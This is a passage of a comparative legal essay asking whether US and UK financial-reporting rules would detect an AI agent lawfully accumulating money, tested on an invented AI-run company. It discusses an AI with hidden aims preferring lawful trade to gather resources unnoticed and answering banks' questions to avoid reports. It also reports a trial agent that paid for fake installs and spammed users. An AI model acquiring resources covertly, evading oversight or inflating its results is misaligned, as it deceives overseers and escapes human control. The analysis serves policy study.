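# Would existing financial reporting laws catch lawful but worrying accumulation of money by AI? The United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, the European Union and Canada compared

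## How financial reporting works, and the AI-run company used as a test

Most countries require banks and certain other businesses to report some of their customers' transactions to the government. Legislators designed these duties to fight money laundering, which is disguising criminal proceeds as honest income, and later extended them to cover the financing of terrorism. "Financial reporting" here refers to these duties, not to a company's published accounts. The reports are confidential, and the customer normally never learns of them.

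An AI agent is software that works towards a goal through many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a payment card, without a person approving each step. Agents now operate some bank accounts and payment cards. If an agent stole money, a bank could treat the proceeds like those of any other theft. An agent that earned money lawfully and kept accumulating it is a harder case, because most reporting laws start from suspected crime. How much harder depends on which of five regimes applies: the US Bank Secrecy Act, the UK Proceeds of Crime Act, the Dutch system of unusual-transaction reports, the EU regulation that replaces the Dutch rules on 10 July 2027, or Canada's mix of business reports and security disclosures. The differences are easiest to see by applying each regime to the same company.

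### From a bank's alert to an investigator's desk

A reporting entity is a business that the law requires to report. Banks are the main reporting entities. Most countries also include payment firms, crypto-asset exchanges and casinos, and many include notaries, accountants or estate agents. Sellers of software or cloud computing generally have no duty to report, even when a customer spends large sums. Reports go to the national financial intelligence unit (FIU), the government body that analyses them and passes some on. Some FIUs are part of a police force or a ministry, while others are separate bodies.

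The trigger is the legal condition that makes a transaction or a customer reportable. For a threshold report, the trigger is a payment of a given kind reaching a fixed amount, and the bank must report it even if nobody finds it suspicious. A suspicion report depends on the bank's judgement, which usually forms over several days and involves several members of staff.

Suppose a small courier firm has an account with a bank. When the firm opened it, the bank carried out customer due diligence, which meant checking who owned and controlled the firm, what the firm did and how much money it expected to move. Monitoring software compares the firm's payments with this information and with standard warning patterns. In one week 90,000 euros arrive from a dozen private individuals, and the firm sends nearly all of it abroad on the same day. The software raises an alert.

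Bank analysts review the alerts and close most of them quickly, because most have a harmless explanation. This time the analyst finds none and hands the case to an investigator in the compliance department, who reads the account history, searches the company register and asks the firm for invoices. She words the request as routine, because the law forbids the bank to let a customer know that a report is coming. The invoices list deliveries to addresses that do not exist. The bank's compliance officer suspects money laundering and sends the FIU a report with the names, the account numbers, the payments and a short explanation of what looks wrong. The bank must suspect that a crime produced the money, but it usually does not have to identify that crime, which is called the predicate offence.

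At the FIU, software matches the names against earlier reports and other databases the unit can access. FIUs in large economies receive far more reports than their staff could read closely, so a report that matches nothing may stay in the database. This report matches two from other banks about payments to the same foreign recipient, and an FIU analyst combines the three into a file on a suspected fraud. The FIU sends the file to the police, a step called onward disclosure. The file gives a detective a lead, but the detective needs legal powers to freeze the money or obtain records that a court will accept as evidence. Those powers depend on the suspected offence.

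Each of these stages assumes a human customer with human habits. In the opinion piece *Looking beyond KYC, banks now need to 'know your agent'* (KYC is the bankers' rule "know your customer"), Zor Gorelov warns that continuous automated transfers can confuse systems built to detect abnormal human behaviour. He gives the harmless example of an assistant that moves any balance above 2,000 dollars into savings every day. The confusion could produce false alerts or missed ones. The comparison of the five regimes covers the separate question of whether a bank could tell that an AI is in control.

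### Three gates

The courier firm's file had to pass three gates before it reached the detective, and every reporting regime has some form of them. The reporting gate, or trigger, determines what a reporting entity must send to the FIU. At the selection gate, the FIU analyses the reports and decides which deserve attention, within any legal limits on that choice. The disclosure gate determines who may receive the FIU's information and for what purpose.

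A country's rules can be broad on what banks must report and narrow on what officials may take from those reports, or the reverse, because the two sets of rules address different concerns. A bank sees little beyond its own customers' payments, so legislators who fear missing something have good reason to make banks report early and on thin grounds. Once the reports are in a government database, privacy becomes a concern because they describe people and companies that nobody has charged with anything, and privacy law favours strict limits on what officials may take out. A country can therefore collect a report on every foreign transfer above a fixed amount and still allow its financial intelligence unit (FIU) to release one only when analysis points to a crime. Another country may require banks to report only suspected crime but let dozens of agencies search whatever the banks have sent.

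For a company that breaks no law, the breadth of reporting requirements can therefore be misleading on its own. A threshold report could put the company's payments in the FIU's database without anyone suspecting anything, among a very large number of ordinary business payments. They would reach somebody able to respond only if the FIU had a reason to select them and a lawful recipient to send them to. The recipient would also need its own powers to act. A detective has nothing to investigate if the company has committed no offence, whereas a security service or a tax authority works under other conditions.

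### The international baseline

The common core of these regimes comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that the G7 countries founded in 1989. FATF (2012) presents its Recommendations as an international standard that countries should implement through measures suited to their own legal and financial systems. FATF adopted the current set in February 2012 and last amended it in June 2026. *The 40 Recommendations*, an older page about the standard, describes it as a political commitment by many countries, not a binding convention. The commitment still carries weight because FATF assesses countries against the standard and publicly lists those with serious failings.

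Under Recommendation 20, countries should legally require financial institutions to report promptly to the FIU when they suspect, or have reasonable grounds to suspect, that funds are the proceeds of crime or are related to terrorist financing. Because reasonable grounds are enough, a bank cannot excuse itself by having failed to notice the obvious. The duty has no minimum amount and covers attempted transactions. But the suspicion must be about crime or terrorism, so a banker who finds a customer baffling but has no reason to think the money is criminal or meant for terrorists has nothing to report under Recommendation 20.

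A separate duty applies to transactions that are merely strange. The interpretive note to Recommendation 10, which deals with customer due diligence, tells institutions to examine the background and purpose of complex or unusually large transactions, and of unusual patterns of transactions, that have no apparent economic or lawful purpose. A legal payment can therefore fall under this duty if it makes no economic sense. The bank looks into the payment, records what it finds and may watch the customer more closely afterwards. It files a report only if the enquiry gives it grounds to suspect crime or terrorist financing. National legislators have connected the duties to examine and to report in different ways, and much of the difference between the five regimes lies in how far a transaction's strangeness alone can contribute to a report.

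Recommendation 10 also covers customers whom the bank cannot properly identify. The bank must establish the beneficial owner, defined as the natural person who ultimately owns or controls the customer. If it cannot complete its checks, it should refuse or end the relationship and consider making a suspicion report. The definition assumes that a human ultimately owns or controls every customer. If the bank finds no such person through the ownership structure or other means of control, the interpretive note tells it to identify the natural person who is the customer's most senior manager.

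The baseline is also built around crime at the later gates. Under Recommendation 29, the FIU receives reports, analyses them and passes on the results. Under the accompanying note, it should be able to pass them on without being asked when there are grounds to suspect money laundering, a predicate offence or terrorist financing. Countries may go further, and some do. FATF has also widened the standard over the years. In October 2018 it extended the standard to crypto-assets and the firms that handle them, and in March 2022 it added new definitions of nominee shareholders and directors, people who hold a position on behalf of somebody else. None of the changes FATF lists up to February 2025 deals with a customer directed by software.

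### Why lawful accumulation worries researchers

Researchers call an AI system misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that systems with very different final goals would tend to share certain intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources, because resources help with almost any goal. By this argument, an AI system could have a reason to collect money even if it did not value money for its own sake. It could use the money to rent computers to run more copies of itself and to pay people to do what software cannot.

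Some recent papers describe this loop as a design goal. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes agents that automatically spend part of their revenue on rented processors and part on hiring other agents, and reinvest whenever a surplus builds up. This is a proposal with no working business behind it. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) argues that systems able to acquire, manage and spend resources are a qualitatively new kind of AI.

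Lawful accumulation is harder to notice than theft, whose victims complain to banks and the police. An agent with hidden aims and some foresight would therefore have good reason to prefer honest trade, which brings in money without arousing suspicion. Any harm would come from what the agent could later do with these resources, and no predicate offence would exist when it acquired them.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the overlap between the two fields, raises a serious objection to the idea that money makes an agent independent. It argues that whoever administers the servers can still shut them down, and that a crypto-asset wallet only lets software pay without human approval, which programs could already do through conventional finance. The survey is right about wallets, but its objection is weaker when an agent rents its servers through a company in good standing, because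 the cloud provider sees a customer who pays on time and the person entitled to cancel the contract has stopped paying attention.

The other objection is the burden of excessive reporting. Many profitable software companies grow fast and spend heavily on computing, and governments generally want more of them. A law that obliged banks to report them all would expose many innocent firms to official scrutiny and overwhelm the FIU with reports. Concern about AI does not remove that burden, which counts against any proposal to widen the trigger until the worrying company can be described in a way that excludes most of the harmless ones.

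### What AI agents have done with money so far

AI agents do not need accounts in their own names to spend money. According to *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025), several products already let them make purchases through a customer's bank account or existing card networks. Earning money is a harder test, and a few trials have used real money to see whether agents with such access can do it.

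The largest by money is Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in working businesses, took a three-year lease at 7,500 dollars a month and gave an agent named Luna 100,000 dollars and a company payment card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). When the shop opened in April 2026, Luna ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Told to make a profit, it chose the stock, designed the logo and hired the staff. After four months the shop had lost 62,000 dollars, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which cites reporting by the New York Times. Four months' rent comes to 30,000 dollars, so a good part of the loss was fixed before Luna sold anything. Luna made matters worse by approving every request for time off, including some that left the shop without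 staff and forced it to close. It also offered to send an employee an advance through a payment app on which it had no account.

The people around Luna matter as much to the test as the losses. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) quotes, from Business Insider, one of the founders saying that they had signed the lease and helped with permits. The employees have contracts with Andon Labs, as Fortune (2026) also reports, although the agent decided whom to hire. A bank looking at this business would find an ordinary start-up with two identifiable founders who read the agent's messages.

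Bottleneck Labs, which also tests agents on real businesses, ran a shorter trial with fewer people involved. *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that had 24 hours to grow a live iPhone app as much as possible. The agent had full control of a computer, a checking account holding 250 dollars and a virtual payment card with another 100. The app went from 61 users to 66 and earned no new revenue, and the agent's balance fell from 350 dollars to 250.50. (The post's headline puts the loss at 447 dollars, more than the fall in the balance.) Much of the trouble was with making payments. The agent created a virtual card through the bank's software interface but could not retrieve its security code because that part of the interface was broken. Its login to the other card expired, and it then signed in with a wrong address whose wallet was empty. It also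 tried a direct bank transfer but could not authenticate because the experimenters had not given it the credentials.

The same agent also began to act dishonestly. After failing to advertise the app through normal channels, it set up a $99.50 campaign that paid testers to install the app and buy the product, which would have inflated its figures. It also sent repeated unwanted emails to existing users. A company that pays for fake customers gives its bank a conventional reason for suspicion, so an agent under pressure may be easier to catch than one that keeps to the rules.

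A more favourable result comes from Project Vend, a small shop that Anthropic set up in its San Francisco office with Andon Labs. It had a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. An AI agent had to keep the shop stocked, set prices and avoid bankruptcy. The first phase, run on Claude Sonnet 3.7, lost money, partly because employees talked the agent into selling metal cubes far below cost, according to The Decoder. The second phase used newer models and better software for keeping track of customers, and added sites in New York and London. Anthropic reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared. The scale stayed small. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) gives total sales of just over 14,000 dollars for a network of seven vending machines, which the company monitored for deception and for attempts by the agents to gain power.

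Spending money well is a separate skill, and AI agents are still inconsistent at it. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) gave agents a wallet and had them buy data for financial research. Agents paid again in 52 of the 108 encounters in which a seller demanded a second payment for data they had already bought.

None of these trials shows an agent that built a growing income from strangers over many months without human help, or one that paid for its own computing from its earnings. Bottleneck Labs supplied the computer and unlimited use of the model. The profitable shop was in the offices of the company that made the model, and its customers worked there. No agent in these trials opened a bank account as a customer in its own right. However, Project Vend went from loss to profit within two phases, and the failed card payments in the Bottleneck trial were largely technical faults that a programmer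 could fix in an afternoon, so the losses should not be read as a lasting limit.

### The test company

The company used below to test all five regimes is invented, and it is more capable and better behaved than anything in these trials. It sells software and data services online. Its registered owner opened the bank account and answered the bank's questions truthfully, but no longer directs the business, and an AI agent makes every decision. The agent fits the definition in *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of agents in commerce: it holds assets or payment credentials over time, plans and carries out financial transactions independently without human approval for each one, and deals with outside systems such as banks and exchanges. That definition excludes trading programs that follow fixed rules and assistants that wait for a person to confirm.

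Monthly revenue rises from 20,000 to 400,000 euros within a year. If growth is steady from the first month to the twelfth, that is about 31 per cent a month and about 1.6 million euros in revenue for the year. The company pays its taxes and suppliers and spends the surplus on cloud computing, which lets it serve more customers and also gives the agent more capacity to use as it chooses. None of this is an offence, but nobody knows what the agent would do with ten times the resources.

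In the plain version, every payment is an invoiced bank transfer, and no money goes abroad or into crypto-assets. The company's growth may well trigger an alert, since turnover soon exceeds what the owner expected when the account was opened. An analyst reviewing the alert will find real customers, matching invoices and an obvious commercial purpose. Under the FATF baseline, the bank has nothing to report, because it has examined the unusual pattern and found an explanation.

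In the unexplained-control version, the payments are the same, but when the bank asks the owner during a review who now runs the business, the owner cannot say. A person who owns a company in name while somebody unknown gives the orders is a long-standing warning sign of a front for a criminal. The bank may therefore wrongly suspect crime and report the company for that reason. Under the baseline, it should at least consider a report, and it should end the relationship if it cannot establish who is in control. Ending the relationship would cut the agent off from one bank, but the bank would not necessarily tell any authority why.

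In the cross-border version, the owner and paperwork are the same as in the plain version, but the company sends 30,000 to 50,000 euros at a time to accounts abroad or into crypto-assets. If a regime has a fixed reporting amount for that kind of transfer, these payments are large enough to meet it, so the company could enter an FIU's database without anyone suspecting it of a crime. The payments also involve more reporting entities, such as a crypto-asset exchange, each of which sees only its own part of the company's dealings. Whether the bank must do more than examine the payments depends on what they appear to be for. A transfer to a foreign seller of computing has an obvious purpose. If the company buys crypto-assets and leaves them untouched in a wallet, the purpose is unclear, but on the FATF baseline the analyst still has no crime to suspect.

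## United States: suspicious activity reports under the Bank Secrecy Act

American banks file suspicious activity reports (SARs) with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that serves as the country's FIU. The Bank Secrecy Act, passed in 1970, lets the Treasury require SARs but does not itself oblige banks to file them. Under section 5318(g) of title 31 of the United States Code, as reproduced by OpenJurist, the Secretary of the Treasury may require financial institutions to report "any suspicious transaction relevant to a possible violation of law or regulation". The Treasury has used this power to write separate reporting rules for different kinds of financial business.

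A violation of "law or regulation" need not be a crime. It includes breaches that carry only a civil penalty, such as trading without a required licence. FATF's Recommendation 20 is narrower, covering the proceeds of crime and terrorist financing. If Congress or a state required companies run by autonomous agents to register, a payment by an unregistered one would be relevant to a possible violation, and the Treasury could demand reports of it without further legislation. The test company, however, breaks no law or regulation.

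### The bank rule, limb by limb

The rule for banks is section 1020.320 of title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The government's online edition, eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, gives the text as of August 2026. A bank must report a transaction of at least a minimum amount if the bank knew or should have suspected that the transaction met any one of three conditions.

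The minimum for a report is 5,000 dollars, in one transaction or several combined, and attempted transactions count. FATF's standard has no minimum, so the American rule is slightly narrower. The test company is well above the minimum from its first month.

The bank must report if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that one of the rule's conditions is met. "Reason to suspect" makes the test partly objective, like the "reasonable grounds" in FATF's standard.

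The illegal-funds limb covers money derived from illegal activities. It also covers transactions meant to disguise such money, including who owns or controls it, as part of a plan to break federal law or avoid a reporting requirement. Hiding a company's real decision-maker does not satisfy this limb if the company's money was earned lawfully.

The evasion limb covers transactions meant to evade the Bank Secrecy Act's regulations. The standard case is structuring, in which a customer splits a large cash deposit into smaller ones to stay under the $10,000 threshold for cash reports. Structuring is unlawful even if the cash was legally obtained. The test company handles no cash and is not trying to avoid reports. This limb would become relevant only if someone arranged the company's payments to keep the bank from learning what the regulations require it to find out.

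The unexplained-transaction test, which does not refer to crime or evasion, applies to a transaction that has "no business or apparent lawful purpose" or is "not the sort in which the ...". The bank must also know of no reasonable explanation for the transaction after examining the available facts, including its background and possible purpose.

This limb goes well beyond the FATF baseline, which requires a report on a strange transaction only if the bank's enquiry points to crime or terrorist financing. Under the American limb, the bank must also report if its enquiry finds no explanation. This is in effect an unusual-transaction trigger inside a regime that otherwise deals with violations of law. The Code of Federal Regulations (2002) already contained the same wording.

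The Treasury wrote a narrower version of this provision for money services businesses, a category that includes money transmitters and many American crypto-asset exchanges. In the eCFR text, that version covers transactions that serve no business or apparent lawful purpose, but not those that are merely unexpected for the customer. One likely reason is that a money transmitter often serves people it has never met before and does not know what is normal for them.

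### Does the statute confine the limb to possible violations?

The regulation's clause on unexplained transactions, read alone, would cover a lawful payment that nobody can explain. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether it does, because that depends on how the regulation relates to the statute.

The first argument for the narrow reading is that a regulation cannot impose a duty that goes further than its statute, and Congress authorised the Treasury to demand only reports of suspicious transactions relevant to a possible violation. The first sentence of the bank rule repeats that statutory phrase, which suggests that the Treasury saw the limbs as ways of finding possible violations, not as additions to them. The rule also allows banks to file voluntarily, with protection from lawsuits, when they believe that a transaction is relevant to a possible violation but no limb requires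 a report. It would be odd if the compulsory reports could cover transactions with a weaker link to illegality than the voluntary ones. A court today would also give less weight to a broad reading by the Treasury, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright* in 2024 that judges must interpret statutes for themselves instead of deferring to agencies.

In October 2025 FinCEN and the federal banking regulators published answers to four questions about SARs, the first of them about structuring. The law firm Orrick's *FinCEN Issues FAQs Clarifying SAR Reporting Requirements* (2025) took from that answer that banks must file only where they know, suspect or have reason to suspect unlawful activity. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) makes the more limited point that transactions at or near the 10,000-dollar threshold do not require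 a SAR on that ground alone. The answer treats evasion as one of several criteria and does not discuss unexplained transactions. The agencies add that they have not altered any existing legal requirement. Orrick's summary is a fair account of structuring but weak evidence about payments that are merely unexplained.

The broad reading relies on the structure of the rule. Any one limb makes a transaction reportable, so the limb on unexplained transactions would add little to the others if it also required suspicion of illegality. Courts usually avoid interpretations that make part of a text redundant. QuickCEN's *Reports by mutual funds of suspicious transactions* includes this limb and a separate one for use of the fund to facilitate criminal activity, so the Treasury evidently referred to crime where it meant to. The statute also requires only that a transaction be "relevant to" a "possible"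 violation, and a payment for which an experienced analyst can find no innocent reason arguably meets that description.

The most workable interpretation treats the limb as a presumption. If a bank has properly investigated a payment and still cannot make sense of it, the bank must treat illegality as possible and report the payment, without having to name the law that somebody may have broken. This interpretation stays within the statute and gives the limb a function of its own. The two readings would then produce different results only in rare cases, such as a payment whose source and destination are demonstrably lawful but whose purpose remains unexplained.

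Even on the broad reading, the limb applies only to transactions without an explanation, and an explanation can be both reasonable and alarming. Suppose a bank learns that an AI agent is buying computing power so that it can earn more money and buy more computing power. The bank now knows that the payments have a lawful commercial purpose, so the limb does not require a report, even if an analyst finds that purpose worrying.

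### Why the Act's purposes do not widen the duty

The Act's stated purposes are broader than the conditions that trigger a report. The purpose clause, section 5311, covers reports that are highly useful in criminal, tax and regulatory investigations, and in intelligence or counterintelligence work to protect against terrorism, and it also mentions safeguarding national security. In a proposal published in April, FinCEN (2026) says that law enforcement and national security agencies depend on banks' reports. A reader of this clause alone might conclude that a bank should report an AI system that is accumulating resources, because a security agency would want to know.

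That conclusion is mistaken because the purpose clause records what Congress wanted to achieve and does not order a bank to do anything. Regulators could not penalise a bank under section 1020.320 for withholding information that the section does not require it to report, even if security officials would have found it interesting. Congress also set the Treasury's power over SARs in specific words. A court may use the Act's purposes to interpret an unclear phrase, and in a close case they might favour reporting, but the court cannot use them to delete the words "possible violation". Some other powers do refer back to the purposes, including the power to issue targeting orders, which temporarily add reporting duties in named areas. The intelligence purpose is also narrower than it sounds, because Congress tied it to protection against terrorism.

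The Act's purposes matter more once a report exists. Under the bank rule, officials may disclose a SAR only as far as their duties require and in a way consistent with the Act. Since the Act's purposes include intelligence and national security, a security agency can properly receive a SAR that a bank filed for an ordinary reason. The grounds for disclosing a SAR are therefore broader than the grounds for filing one, but this makes no difference to a company on which no bank has filed.

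### The test company at an American bank

Suppose the test company is American and banks in the United States. When it opened its account, the bank had to identify every individual who owned at least 25 per cent of the company and one individual "with significant responsibility to control, manage, or direct" it. Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026) sets out both tests. The registered owner met them at the time. The bank had to verify the owner's identity but did not have to prove independently that the owner ran the business. According to National Law Review's *FinCEN’s Proposed CDD Rule*, a bank may rely on what the customer tells it about ownership and control unless it learns facts that reasonably call the information into question. FinCEN proposed changes to these checks in November 2026 but would keep both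 tests.

A federal ownership register would give the bank little help because, as Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) explains, a final rule has permanently exempted American companies from reporting their beneficial owners to FinCEN since August 2026. The bank must still develop a risk profile of each customer and monitor the account against it. In practice, this profile helps the bank judge what activity to expect of "the particular customer" under the suspicious activity rule.

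In the plain version, rapid growth raises an alert, and the analyst notices that the company pays no wages. A company with a large turnover and no staff looks like a shell company, so the analyst has good reason to investigate. Only the unexplained-transaction limb could apply, because payments on this scale are unexpected for the customer. Invoices, contracts and a working product explain the payments. If the company discloses that an AI agent does the work, the bank has an innocent explanation for the missing wages too, even though this is the fact that would most interest a researcher worried about AI. The analyst correctly closes the alert without filing a report.

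The unexplained-transaction limb is hard to apply to the unexplained-control version, because the invoices are just as good and each transaction has an obvious business purpose. The bank cannot explain its customer, but that limb concerns transactions. The analyst would probably turn to the illegal-funds limb instead, because the owner looks like a front for a criminal. The bank has no direct evidence of a crime, but "reason to suspect" does not require proof. The owner's answer also casts doubt on the information the bank collected when it opened the account. The bank must therefore find out again which individual is responsible for the company, and an AI agent is not an individual.

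An American bank would therefore probably report this version. It has 30 days to file after first detecting the facts and may take another 30 if it has not identified a suspect, which could easily happen here. The alert might still close if the owner found the contract for the agent, showed the bank the agent's instructions and took responsibility for the business again. Otherwise, the SAR would describe a suspected front company with an unknown controller. It might not mention AI, and an investigator reading it would look for a hidden person.

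In the cross-border version, the bank would not report the transfers for their size alone, because the 10,000-dollar threshold applies to cash and the company sends its 30,000 to 50,000 euros electronically. *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* (Keely, 2026) reported that in November FinCEN withdrew a six-year-old proposal on cross-border transfers. It would have lowered the amount at which financial institutions must collect and pass on identifying information, and extended the requirement to crypto-assets. Even that proposal concerned records passed between institutions, not routine reports to FinCEN.

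The most predictable report might come from the company itself. An American company must file an annual report on its foreign financial accounts if they hold more than 10,000 dollars in total at any time in the year. FinCEN received 1.7 million of these reports in fiscal 2024. A law-abiding agent would make sure the company filed. But the duty covers only accounts that the company has an interest in or authority over, so paying a foreign supplier directly would not trigger it.

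Invoices settle any alert about payments to foreign sellers of computing. Crypto-assets that sit untouched in a wallet are unexpected for a software company, so the rule on unexplained transactions applies, and the analyst will want to ask why the company holds them. Morrison Foerster notes that in September 2026 FinCEN and the banking regulators confirmed that a bank may ask about the purpose of a transaction or the source of funds without breaching the secrecy of suspicious activity reports.

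The owner no longer directs the business, so the agent would probably draft the reply to the bank. It might truthfully write that the company is building a reserve for future computing costs. Many companies keep reserves, some of them in crypto-assets, and most analysts would accept the answer. If the company refused to reply, or its answer made no sense, the bank would normally have to file a report. So the bank's decision would depend on how well the agent answers, and an agent capable of running this company would presumably answer well. The crypto-asset exchange is less likely to file a report, because its customers ordinarily buy and hold crypto-assets, and the rule for exchanges may not include the test of whether a transaction is unexpected for the customer.

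### What would happen to the report

A SAR on the unexplained-control version would be one of several million filed that year. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) reports more than 4.105 million filings for 2025, about 8 per cent more than the year before, and attributes its figures to FinCEN. Banks, savings associations and credit unions filed 2.193 million of them.

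Accounts of FinCEN's annual reviews give higher totals. ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025) gives 4.7 million SARs for fiscal 2024, or about 12,870 a day, and OlarteMoure's *Where Dirty Money Stops* gives 4.8 million for fiscal 2025. The growth rate in the Forvis Mazars figures implies about 3.8 million SARs for calendar 2024, so the annual review totals are higher by roughly 700,000 or more in both years. The US fiscal year starts three months before the calendar year, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. It is more likely that the counts differ in what they include.

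The ten largest filers submitted about 45 per cent of all suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2024, according to FinCEN. If those ten changed how their software treats companies without staff, the number of reports on AI-run businesses could rise or fall considerably even if the law stayed the same.

Investigators often find these reports by searching for names they already have. The IRS (2026) states that its criminal investigation division checked 94 per cent of its cases against Bank Secrecy Act filings in fiscal 2025, in more than 3.9 million searches. FinCEN also looks for patterns across reports, usually by type of crime. One analysis described by Morrison Foerster linked 33,904 reports to suspected investment scams involving digital assets, worth about 12.7 billion dollars. Nobody has opened a case on the test company, and its business does not resemble a scam. A search by name or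 by type of fraud would probably miss its report unless the owner or a business partner was already under investigation.

### Less attention for low-risk customers

Treasury policy since 2025 has been to reduce the effort banks spend on reports that investigators rarely use. When FinCEN (2025) announced the October answers, Under Secretary John Hurley complained of "noise" in the system and promised to "de-prioritize low-value activity".

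Two of the answers affect the test company directly. A bank that has filed a SAR does not have to review separately whether the suspicious activity has continued. It may rely on its ordinary monitoring if that monitoring is reasonably designed. Banks can still follow the older practice of filing repeat reports, with the next SAR due 150 days after they first detected the activity. So a bank that reported the company when it was receiving 20,000 euros a month would not automatically have to review it again when the amount reached 400,000. The agencies also confirmed that a bank need not document a decision not to file. An analyst could close the alert on the plain version without recording a reason, and a colleague looking at the company a year later would then have nothing to compare its behaviour with.

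The rule that FinCEN proposed on 10 April 2026 would make the larger change. It concerns the anti-money-laundering programmes that financial institutions must maintain, meaning their internal procedures, training, testing and responsible staff. The public could comment until 9 June, and the Federal Reserve proposed matching requirements for its banks in July. The rule does not appear to be final. Morrison Foerster still described the agencies' programme rules as proposals on 26 October, and news coverage up to 1 December shows no final version.

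The proposal would revise the rules on compliance programmes, not the SAR rule's tests for when a bank must report. Although the tests would stay the same, the change could affect reporting, because FinCEN quotes a provision that Congress added in the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, under which a bank's compliance programme, including its risk assessment, should guide its reports. The proposal would require banks to direct more attention and resources to higher-risk customers and activities "rather than toward lower-risk customers and activities". Under an earlier draft, from 2024, banks would only have had to take both kinds of customer into account. Commenters objected that examiners might still penalise a bank for moving staff away from low-risk customers, and FinCEN withdrew that draft.

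The proposal would also have regulators take major action over how a bank ran a properly established programme only if the failures were significant or systemic. A bank that expects tolerance for isolated mistakes has less reason to file doubtful SARs to protect itself. The threat of punishment would remain. In August 2026 FinCEN imposed a $125 million penalty on UBS Financial Services for wilful violations, the largest it has imposed on a broker-dealer under the Act.

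The likely effect is fewer reports of odd but lawful conduct. The risks banks must assess are money laundering, terrorist financing and similar illicit finance. A domestic company with invoiced income, no cash transactions and an identified owner would normally score low on these, and the plain version of the test company fits that description at every level of revenue. Its growth might produce fewer alerts than it does now, or analysts might read the alerts more quickly.

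The same rule could require banks to watch AI-run companies more closely if money launderers began to hide behind them, and honest companies would attract some of the scrutiny. Banks would have to update their risk assessments when new types of customer significantly changed their risks. FinCEN gives the example of a bank that keeps treating a new type of customer as low-risk after its own testing shows that the type is high-risk, and considers that such a bank's programme would not be reasonably designed.

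The Treasury could also influence banks through its list of national priorities, which they would have to review and, where appropriate, include in their risk assessments. The current list dates from June 2021 and has eight entries, including fraud. The law requires an update at least every four years, yet the April 2026 proposal still referred to the 2021 list. An entry on companies controlled by autonomous software would direct banks' attention to them, but the Treasury would have to present it as an illicit finance concern, since that is what the priorities are for.

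FinCEN also wants the new rule to reduce the pressure on banks to close accounts without a good risk-based reason. In the unexplained-control version, that might encourage a bank to keep the account open while it pressed the owner for an answer. The agent would keep its access to the payment system for longer, but the bank would also continue to see where the money went.

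## United Kingdom: reports of suspected money laundering under the Proceeds of Crime Act

British banks report to the UK Financial Intelligence Unit (UKFIU), part of the National Crime Agency (NCA), which polices serious and organised crime. They also call their reports SARs, and they file them when they suspect money laundering or terrorist financing. British law has no counterpart to the American rule on transactions without an apparent lawful purpose. But Parliament defined the crimes behind money laundering very broadly, and the courts require very little suspicion, so the law can seem to cover almost anything odd.

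### The duty in section 330

Failing to make a required report is a criminal offence under section 330 of the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2021). Individual employees can commit the offence, which gives them a personal reason to report.

The duty applies to an employee who knows or suspects that "another person is engaged in money laundering", or who has reasonable grounds to suspect it even if she does not. The information must have reached her in the course of business in the regulated sector, which includes banks, payment firms, crypto-asset exchanges, accountants and estate agents. She must also be able to identify the launderer or locate the laundered property, or have information that may help someone else do so. She commits the offence if she fails to report as soon as practicable. She normally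 reports to her firm's nominated officer, a colleague appointed to receive such reports, who decides whether to send one to the NCA.

"Another person" can be a company, because English law treats companies, but not software, as persons. A bank can therefore suspect the test company, its owner or somebody hidden behind them of money laundering, but the AI agent cannot itself be the launderer.

Prosecutors have made the offence somewhat easier to charge. The Law Society's *Prosecution of ‘failure to disclose’ offences* recalls that when Parliament debated the Act, the attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, said the offence would be used only where somebody had planned or carried out money laundering. In June 2021 the Crown Prosecution Service changed its guidance so that prosecutors could bring a charge even without enough evidence of laundering. Kingsley Napley noted that prosecutions had been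 rare until then. The change gives employees more reason to report doubtful cases, but the doubt must still be about money laundering.

### Any crime, however small

The meaning of money laundering depends on definitions in section 340 of the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002. Criminal conduct is conduct that is an offence in any part of the United Kingdom, or would be if it occurred there. Criminal property is a person's direct or indirect benefit from criminal conduct, if the alleged offender knows or suspects that it is one. Money laundering covers most things that anyone could do with criminal property, including hiding it, moving it abroad, using it or possessing it.

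The reporting duty in section 330 has no minimum amount and is not limited to a list of serious crimes. The official notes to the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 explain that section 330 replaced a duty to report the laundering of drug money with one that covers the proceeds of any criminal conduct. If a company avoids a cost by committing an offence, section 340 treats the company as having obtained that amount.

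Suppose a man sells sunglasses on a street without the licence the council requires there. This is a minor offence, punishable only by a fine. He pays the day's takings of 60 pounds into his bank account. Because he knows the money is his benefit from an offence, he is laundering money by possessing it. A bank employee who learns at work how he earned it has to report him.

Suppose an AI agent spends 5,000 pounds of its company's money on an obscure crypto-asset on Friday and sells it for 4 million pounds on Monday, having predicted the price rise from public information. The bank confirms with the exchange that the trades happened as the company described. No one has committed an offence, so the 4 million pounds is not criminal property and handling it is not money laundering. The bank has nothing to report, even if its staff have never seen such a profit and want the government to know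 about it.

### How little suspicion the courts require

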